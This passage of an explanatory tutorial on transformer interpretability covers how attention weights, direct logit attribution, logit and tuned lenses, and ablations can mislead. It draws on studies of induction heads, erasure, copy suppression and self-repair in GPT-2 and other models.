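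Dangal and Shakya also gave the models a retrieval task, in which the right name had to rank above three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say this conflicts with the attention measurements, but the two are consistent, because OPT's average attention also falls more slowly with distance. It is harder to explain by attention why both models did better as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, since average attention fell steeply over that range. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which could have affected the results.

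In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, average attention to a token declined smoothly with distance, and by 80 tokens it had lost between 82% and 92% of its value at five tokens. At exactly 100 tokens it jumped to about 3.7 times the five-token value in Llama 3.2 1B and 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B. The jump came from the way they sampled positions, which made the token at that distance coincide with the first token of the text, an attention sink. They left that distance out of their analysis, but a newcomer who saw the jump might conclude that these models have learned to look back 100 tokens.

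### Attention to one number, dependence on another

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. From a sequence of 128 numbers computed from a curve, the model predicts whether the curve's rank is 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or 1 (infinitely many). The models were right about 99% of the time. Each prediction is read from a special token that collects information from the sequence.

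This token's attention patterns look meaningful. In the first layer, 198 of the 200 heads in 50 separately trained models gave more weight to prime-numbered positions than to the others. That makes mathematical sense, because the numbers at prime positions determine all the rest.

Konda then took one representative model, patched one position at a time from rank-0 curves into rank-1 curves, and measured the effect on a scale where 1 is a complete switch of the output. Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, but its attention weight in the head he reports was below 0.01. An even spread would give each position about 0.008, so the head did not weight position 31 unusually heavily. Position 11 had the highest reported weight, 0.101, but an effect below 0.01. Position 13 was high on both measures.

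Some of this gap may arise because the weights belong to a single head, while patching a position affects everything that any head takes from it. The effects are also small, since the evidence about rank is spread over many positions. Still, Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers, and ranking the primes by attention would have put 11 near the top. The broader reading that prime positions matter more than others still holds, since seven of the ten positions with the largest effects are prime, although primes make up only about a quarter of the sequence.

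### Weights over layers instead of words

Newcomers can misread the weights in block attention residuals in the same way as ordinary attention weights. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream at full strength. Block attention residuals replace this fixed sum with a learned mixture, in which softmax weights determine how much each sublayer takes from earlier stages of the model. These weights apply to stages rather than to words, but they also seem to show directly where the information comes from.

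Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested that reading on a 600-million-parameter model that had to look up a value in a short list of key-value pairs. He grouped the earlier stages into four sources, removed one at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer dropped.

| Source | Weight in attention sublayers | Drop when removed there | Weight in MLP sublayers | Drop when removed there |
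|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks of layers | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP sublayers, the current block has more than twice the weight of the starting vectors, but removing it does about a fifth as much damage. Part of the reason is that the table averages over all 28 layers, which hides the fact that nearly all the damage from removing the starting vectors occurs in the first third of them.

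As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary model without learned mixing into the same software, which assigned it weights from a fixed formula. The software displayed a tidy set of weights for this model too, with 0.84 on the current block for every input, which looked like a finding but reflected nothing the model had learned. The main result comes from one trained model that got only 54% of four-way choices right, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. Javadov also notes that removing a source may do no harm even though it carries information, if the model can get that information elsewhere.

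Attention patterns can also agree with the results of interventions. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports patching experiments on 45 small models with two attention layers. In each model, one layer had a sparse pattern, concentrated on few tokens, and the other had a diffuse one. The sparse layer came first in 31 models and second in 14. In both groups, patching the sparse layer's output carried over much of the distinction under study, and patching the diffuse layer as well added nothing. The pattern reliably indicated which layer mattered in these models, but it took patching to establish that.

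### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known case in which an attention pattern led to a sound account of a prediction. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and makes the model more likely to write "sat" again. Elhage and colleagues first described these heads in 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in 34 models of many sizes (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

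On ordinary text, a head might attend to "sat" for another reason, such as verbs often following nouns. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Such a sequence has no grammar or meaning, so a head that still attends to the token after the earlier copy must be responding to the repetition. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly the head attends to that token.

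By definition, an induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to. Prefix-matching scores, which measure only where a head attends, would not distinguish two heads that Olsson and colleagues describe in a model with 13 billion parameters. One has a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89, and it repeats text literally. The other scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On text in several languages, it attends to the word in the earlier sentence that corresponds to the next word, and helps the model translate it.

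To find the right token, the induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to copy "cat" into the residual stream at "sat", which at first contains nothing about the word before it. If this explanation is right, a model with one attention layer cannot form induction heads. None of the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues studied did, and they gained little from having more preceding text. The researchers then changed the design so that each key also contained part of the previous token's key, which removes the need for the earlier head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner in training.

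The account also predicts particular errors. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, and Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after they formed. The model became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley".

Finally, when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, the models lost almost all of the benefit from earlier text. They call this their strongest evidence. They ran no ablations in large models and rate the case there as mainly correlational. Removing a head also removes everything else it does, so these ablations don't isolate the effect of its attention pattern. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested the pattern separately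 by blocking only the attention from each token to the one that followed its earlier copy. Performance on tasks with a few worked examples fell about as far as when the whole heads were removed, so these heads do depend on that pattern.

Later work shows why a high prefix-matching score is not enough without such tests. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studied models whose training did not reward copying from earlier text, and found that prefix-matching patterns still appeared, though more weakly. Heads that attend to the previous token are useful for other purposes, such as joining word fragments, and later heads can pick up their output and produce the pattern as a by-product. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for the best induction head in each of eight small models, compared with about 0.01 expected for a random head. Removing that head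 clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Other heads may do the same job in those models, and testing this would require removing them together.

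## What does a high direct logit attribution score measure?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores what a head or MLP layer writes, while an attention pattern shows where a head reads from. The score estimates a causal quantity, the component's direct effect on the logits, but leaves out whatever later components do with the output. It can also be a very inaccurate estimate of the direct effect.

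### Computing the score

Let r be the residual stream at the final "to" of the Mary-and-John sentence, after the last layer. It is a sum of component outputs, counting the starting vectors as one of them:

r = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

Write m(r) for the average that the final LayerNorm subtracts, σ for the standard deviation it divides by, and γ and β for its learned scale and shift. The unembedding takes the dot product of the result with one learned vector per token. If d is the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John", then

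logit(Mary) − logit(John) = d · [γ ⊙ (r − m(r)) / σ + β]

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. DLA uses the stored value of σ from the actual run, so each component can go through the formula separately:

DLA(c) = d · [γ ⊙ (c − m(c))] / σ

The scores of all the components, plus a constant d · β that is the same for every text, add up exactly to the logit difference.

A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so its score can be split into one part per token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the logit of the next token.

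The direct effect takes a little more work. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compute it by subtracting c from r after the last layer and running the final step again:

direct effect(c) = d · LN(r) − d · LN(r − c)

Here LN is the full LayerNorm, with σ recomputed for the residual stream without the component's output. The calculation covers only the direct path from the component to the final layer, and it compares the component's actual output with an output of zero.

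### A small example

The table below uses invented numbers. The residual stream has two entries, d is (2, 1), and the normalisation divides the stream by its Euclidean length. The final stream is (3, 4), so the stored divisor is 5.

| Component, in order | Output | DLA score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | (1, 1) | 0.6 |
| Early head | (4, 2) | 2.0 |
| Later head | (−3, −1.5) | −1.5 |
| Last MLP layer | (1, 2.5) | 0.9 |
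| Final stream | (3, 4) | 2.0 |

The early head's score is as large as the whole logit difference, and it would come first in a ranked list. But suppose the later head reads what the early head wrote and writes −0.75 times that vector. If the early head had written nothing, the later head would have written nothing either. With the divisor still at 5, the logit difference would have been 1.5 instead of 2.0, so the early head's overall effect was to raise it by 0.5, a quarter of the head's score.

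Both numbers are correct. The 2.0 is the early head's direct effect, and the 0.5 is its total effect with the divisor held fixed. The mistake is to read the 2.0 as the total effect. A newcomer could also conclude from the table that the later head works against "Mary", when it only removes most of an earlier vector.

### The error from the stored divisor

The last MLP layer in the table has a score of 0.9. Without its output, the stream would be (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5, half the stored divisor. The logit difference would then be 5.5 / 2.5 = 2.2, up from 2.0. So the MLP layer's true direct effect is −0.2, and its DLA score has the wrong sign. The output pointed towards "Mary", but it also lengthened the stream, and dividing by this greater length shrank all the other contributions to the logit difference.

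For a component that is small next to the stream, and with this simple normalisation, a first-order approximation gives the size of the error:

direct effect(c) ≈ DLA(c) − (logit difference) × (c · r) / |r|²

The last factor is the component's share of the stream's length. For the MLP layer, this share is 0.52, which gives an estimated direct effect of −0.14. Two-entry vectors exaggerate the problem because each component makes up a large part of the stream, whereas in GPT-2 Small more than 150 components contribute to the stream.

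Baroni and colleagues computed direct logit attribution (DLA) and the direct effect for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The gap between the two was large, averaging 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

They then replaced the model's LayerNorm divisors with constants, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement so that it could adapt. The modified model's loss on web text was only about 0.07 higher than that of a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms intact. The DLA error was 0% in the modified model, because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. It was 58% in the control model, so fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error.

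The 49% figure applies to the logit of the correct next token and may not carry over to a logit difference. In the approximation above, the error grows with the quantity under study. Adding the same number to all 50,000 logits changes no probability, so a single logit can be large for reasons unrelated to its token's probability.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found a related problem when removing components. Removal shortens the stream, so the final division inflates all the logits together, and the target's logit can rise even though the model has become less likely to choose it. On GPT-2, the ratio of the actual change in the raw logit to the change DLA predicts was negative. He therefore measures the target's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. This difference cancels any amount added equally to all the logits but not a factor that multiplies them all, which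 is why the result for the MLP layer in the example was still wrong.

The formula also assumes that a layer's output enters the residual stream unchanged. Some models normalise the output first, and *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that per-head scores on these models can be about three times too large.

Direct logit attribution scores add up in logits but not in probabilities. *IG-Lens* (2026) points this out and proposes a method that does divide up the probability. A component that raises the logit difference between two tokens by 1 multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7. If the odds were even, the favoured token goes from 50% to 73% of the two tokens' combined probability. If the odds were already 20 to 1 in its favour, it goes from 95% to 98%.

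### Adding up many scores

Positive and negative direct logit attribution scores largely cancel, so a claim such as "this head supplies 30% of the answer" depends on whether one divides by the net score or by the total with signs ignored. Oskin trained a model to the GPT-2 Small design and split it into 46,080 components, each a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net score, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored took 23,971. Across eighteen models, the negative scores for the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the size of the net score.

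Ranking components by signed score does find ones that matter. Oskin found that removing the 128 highest-scoring components at the position of the prediction changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. A component's share of the net score also correlated at 0.60 with the damage from deleting it. These results are good evidence that DLA is useful for making a shortlist.

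The sizes of the scores were less reliable. Removing a group of top components lowered the target's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their scores, because other components changed their outputs and partly compensated (self-repair). The scores were also biased towards late layers. The later half of the model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing the top sixteen components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

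The list also has no obvious cutoff. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that find formulas to fit data, and found that circuits built from DLA scores were larger than circuits built by patching. The paper used the same threshold rule for both but calls that choice arbitrary, and a different threshold could have given very different sizes.

### A head whose output later heads erase

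*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest demonstration of a misleading score. It studies GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model that Nanda trained on web text and Python code. The model has four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that space in the residual stream might be scarce, since a model has many more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. Some components might therefore free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak and colleagues call this erasure. One component writes a vector, other components use it, and then a later component reads it and writes its negative.

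To look for erasure, they measured how much of a vector b is present in a vector a:

projection ratio(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if a contains none of b, and −1 if a contains the exact negative of b. They ran the model on 300 samples of its training data and tracked each component's output through the later layers. L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, with both counted from zero) stood out. Its ratio rose to about 1 after it wrote its output, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

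Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. To test whether those heads would write in that direction regardless of L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer-2 heads use to compute their value vectors and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

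Next they compared DLA scores on 30 samples of training data, scoring the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2, because the heads also do other work. L0H2's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.70. The slope of the fitted line was −0.61, so the erasing heads cancelled an average of 0.61 for every unit of L0H2's score. A list of scores would show L0H2 promoting a token and several later heads suppressing it, which looks as if the heads support different answers.

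For the last experiment, Janiak and colleagues found four tokens whose unembedding vectors happened to align with L0H2's output. They then wrote a prompt for each token that made it the natural continuation.

| Prompt | Two most likely tokens | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
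| A Python class that breaks off after "def" | a double underscore, "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

On each prompt, L0H2 had a substantial score in favour of the correct token. If this score had depended on the cupboard sentence, replacing that text should have lowered it. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, 300 times per prompt, and the score hardly changed. L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" regardless of the input. When they did the same to four other high-scoring heads, the scores changed a lot, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

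Under the standard definition of a direct effect, which holds the outputs of later heads fixed, L0H2's output does favour "bottom". Janiak and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that L0H2 makes no direct contribution to these predictions. The erasing heads' response is an indirect effect of the opposite sign. The experiment does rule out the usual reading of the score, because L0H2's output favours "bottom" just as much on 300 unrelated texts and so can't explain why the model predicted "bottom" on this one. Part of the problem is that the score is measured relative to zero. If each head had been compared with its own average on other texts, L0H2's score would have been close to zero on all four prompts, and the four other heads would have kept most of theirs.

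The evidence covers one head in one four-layer model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the four tokens to produce the effect. The study shows that DLA can fail this way but does not estimate how often. Widespread erasure could explain Oskin's large cancelling totals, but so could unrelated outputs that happen to point in opposite directions.

Janiak and colleagues recommend two checks. The first is to score many prompts with different correct answers. If each name is correct in half of a set of Mary-and-John sentences, a head that always raises "Mary" relative to "John" by the same amount scores positively on one half and negatively on the other, so its average score is about zero. The second is to use activation patching alongside DLA to also measure indirect effects.

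### Reading the middle layers with the final vocabulary

DLA applies the final layer to one component's output. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to the whole residual stream partway through the model:

logit lens(h) = LN(h) · W_U

Here h is the residual stream after some layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a list of next-token scores for each layer, which people usually display as a grid with the top token in each cell. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) points out that this calculation is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero.

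Apart from the divisor, the logit lens reading is a running total of DLA scores. In the small example, the total rises from 0.6 to 2.6 after the early head, falls to 1.1 after the later head and ends at 2.0. The later head only deleted a vector, but the fall and rise could easily be misread as the model losing confidence in "Mary" and then regaining it.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-specialists, warns against reading the grid as a record of how the model reaches its answer. The grid looks like one on GPT-2 because the readings converge fairly steadily on the final answer. However, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

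The method also works much less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often just the input token. They also show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. When they averaged the predictions over many texts, they found a systematic preference for some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits, although one model was 75 times the size of the other.

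These failures have two likely causes. Later layers may add something far from zero on average, so leaving them out, like zero ablation, gives the final layer a kind of input it never normally receives. The model may also represent the same information along different directions in different layers, in which case applying the unembedding to the middle layers gives misleading results.

### What the tuned lens changes

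Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens addresses both causes. For each layer it adds a learned matrix A and a learned vector b before the final step:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The vector b stands in for what later layers add on average, and A converts the layer's directions into those the final layer uses. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A and b until the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

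"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens on every model family tested, with much less bias. The paper also tests whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model, by erasing from the residual stream each of the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

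Training the tuned lens to predict the final answer creates a new way to misread its output, because the lens can draw on anything in the stream, including information the model has not yet used. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, and at some layer the model has computed "France" but has not yet looked up the capital. A tuned lens may already display "Paris" because it has learned that such streams usually end in "Paris". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly explains that the regression picks up concepts that later layers will compute, while an interpreter usually wants to know what the stream contains at that point.

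The tuned lens does not always give clearer readings than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both on image tokens inside language models. The tuned lens was better by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of language model and image encoder, and worse for the other three. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the tuned lens slightly reduced readability on four of six models, though that version could only rescale and shift each dimension, a much weaker correction than a full matrix. The same paper also studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. Some steered the model successfully even though the logit lens could not decode them, so a failure to decode is weak evidence that the information is missing.

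*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which is not trained on the final answer. It measures how a tiny change in the stream at one layer would change the final stream, at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix replaces all the later layers. The lens is meant to show which words the stream inclines the model to say, now or later in the text. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are still noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

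*MicroLens* (2026) used interventions to test whether the logit lens and the Jacobian lens find the same directions, and found that they do not. Adding the logit lens direction for a word at the last token made the model say that word on every item at the best layer (between layers 7 and 9), while adding the Jacobian direction worked on at most 7% of items there. The Jacobian directions worked better for changing an intermediate fact. Swapping one entity for another along them produced the new entity's answer for 73% of pairs on one task and 45% on another, compared with 2% and 16% for swaps along the logit lens directions at the same layers. At these layers, the direction that makes the model say a word is a poor guide to the direction it uses when it reasons with that word.

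### A proof that such readings need not mean anything

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, October 2026) proved that training does not necessarily force the middle of a vision transformer into a form that the final layer can read. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The classifier reads its answer from an extra class token. Researchers often apply the same final step to the patch tokens too, and expect the patches that show an elephant to score highest for "elephant".

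The proof uses a toy model with one attention head, which has to classify an object hidden at one position in a row of numbers. Schaffer and colleagues construct a family of weight settings that differ in a number α. For every positive α, and for every α of −1 or below, the class token gives exactly the same logits, and they are the best possible ones for the task. The patch readings differ completely:

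- If α is positive, the object's patch scores higher than the background on average.
- If α is −1 or below, the object's patch scores lower than the background on average.
- As α grows very large in either direction, the difference disappears.

In effect, attention multiplies what it gathers by α and the final step divides by α, so α cancels for the class token. A patch token also contains its own starting vector, which attention never multiplied. Dividing that vector by a negative α flips its sign, and dividing it by a huge α shrinks it almost to zero. The model's answers are the same in every case, so the training loss is too, and training does not select for the setting with readable patches.

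All three outcomes also occur in real models. Schaffer and colleagues counted how often the object's patches outscored the background across a large set of labelled images. For 19 of 25 image classifiers, this happened on more than two thirds of the images. For four others, which also classified accurately, it happened on only 1% to 15% of images. For CLIP and similar models that match images with captions, the figure was never above 23%. In small models trained on synthetic images, changing the random seed sometimes changed the outcome.

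The toy model is very simple, and the theorem does not predict which outcome a given real network will reach. The theorem also concerns patch tokens that the training loss leaves out, whereas a language model's training applies the unembedding at every position. But training applies it only after the last layer, so the middle layers don't have to use the same directions as the final one, and the failures on BLOOM and OPT suggest that they sometimes don't.

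## Why can a component's direct score differ from its full effect?

A component's direct effect on the logits can be much smaller or much larger than its total effect. An early head's output may not directly favour one answer over another, but the answer may still depend on it because later heads use that output. Removing a late head that strongly favours the right answer may change little, because other components compensate. Both happen in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John sentence. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to name the person who receives the drink.

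### The circuit behind the answer

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" into the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
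| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by the induction mechanism |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone removes the name movers |

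Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output at the word "to" with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and kept every other head's output as it was. Only five heads had a large effect, all in the last three layers. The logit difference fell when they patched any of the three name movers and rose when they patched either of the two negative heads. They then looked for the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and kept working backwards to the start of the circuit.

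### Early heads with little or no direct effect

The S-inhibition heads were not among those five heads, so a ranking by direct effect would miss them. To measure their total effect, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four with their outputs on a sentence in which Mary is the giver, then let the later layers recompute. The average logit difference went from 3.55 in favor of the right name to 3.16 in favor of the wrong one.

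Variants of this experiment show that the four heads send the name movers two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name stands in the sentence. Reversing the name signal alone lowered the logit difference to 1.77, and reversing the position signal alone lowered it to −0.99, so the position matters more than the name. Because DLA measures an output only in terms of the final vocabulary, it can easily miss a signal about position.

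The duplicate-token heads are a more extreme case. They act at the second "John", so their direct effect on the prediction at "to" is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues also ran the circuit in isolation, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages. The circuit came within 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The difference fell to 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads and to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads.

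### Late heads that the model can do without

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A newcomer would expect the model to fail without them, because they have the largest positive direct effects.

Other heads had changed their outputs after the knockout. Path patching on the damaged model showed that several heads with small effects before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these as backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four are more varied, and two of them attend equally to both names and copy both. The negative heads also lowered the logit for "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise the logit difference.

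Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured the response. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but fixed the backups' outputs at their values from the undamaged run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response helps preserve the answer. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects.

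The MLP layers show a similar pattern. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 Small still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP layer other than the first. When they knocked out all eleven together, the logit difference fell to −1.1. A component may therefore have a small total effect because others can compensate for its loss, so a small total effect is weak evidence about what the component does in the intact model.

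### What the negative heads are for

The negative heads appear to hurt performance on this task. In the isolated circuit, the logit difference was 4.07 without either head. Restoring only 10.7 lowered it to 3.13, and restoring only 11.10 lowered it to 3.27. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help keep the model from making overconfident mistakes.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of IOI sentences. They found that it mostly performs what they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". On average, this improves the model's predictions. In the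 IOI task, however, the repeated word is the right answer, so the same behaviour lowers the head's direct score.

To test this account, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. That is high for an explanation of one head across all kinds of text, though it leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained.

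It is less clear why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 shifts GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the hedging idea, but McDougall and colleagues warn that it may be incidental. They also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models.

Copy suppression explains part of what happens after the knockout. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before the negative heads act, so those heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' compensation to the two negative heads. The backups compensate by copying "Mary" more. The name movers' output normally makes the negative heads attend more to the name and the backups attend less, and removing the name movers reverses both effects.

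### Self-repair in other models and on other text

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation, or self-repair, came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout can't be the only cause, because they found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without it.

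Researchers in one study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the final token with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

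When a layer is ablated, later layers can partly compensate for it, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. In their examples, after they ablated an attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of only about 0.3. Early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect.

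Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) instead reports ablations of single attention heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens per model. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not appear as a drop in the final logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

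Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor guide to any single prompt. For the same head in Pythia-410M, self-repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, the model predicted the right token better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a given token hardly predicted what ablation would do there.

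### Where the compensation comes from

Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron, only the final normalisation, which inflates the logits when a removal shortens the residual stream. Removing a head that favours the right token often does shorten it, because such a head tends to point in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda derive

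change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers). The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share.

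Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They ask readers to treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. Its contribution depends on what replaces the head's output. For a Pythia-160M head they chose as an illustration, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens tested when they substituted an output from another text, and on all of them when they substituted zero.

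In a second mechanism, some neurons in late MLP layers normally cancel part of what a head wrote, and they cancel less once the head's output is removed. This resembles the erasure that Janiak and colleagues found in GELU-4L. A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But these neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

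Neither mechanism explains why backup name movers copy the name. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals that the job is done. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. As evidence for this, the backups also move names on ordinary text, and they began to do so on the IOI task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the idea doesn't fit every head. In Rushing and Nanda's informal observations, induction heads did not seem to benefit from self-repair.

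### Standby parts or constant opposition?

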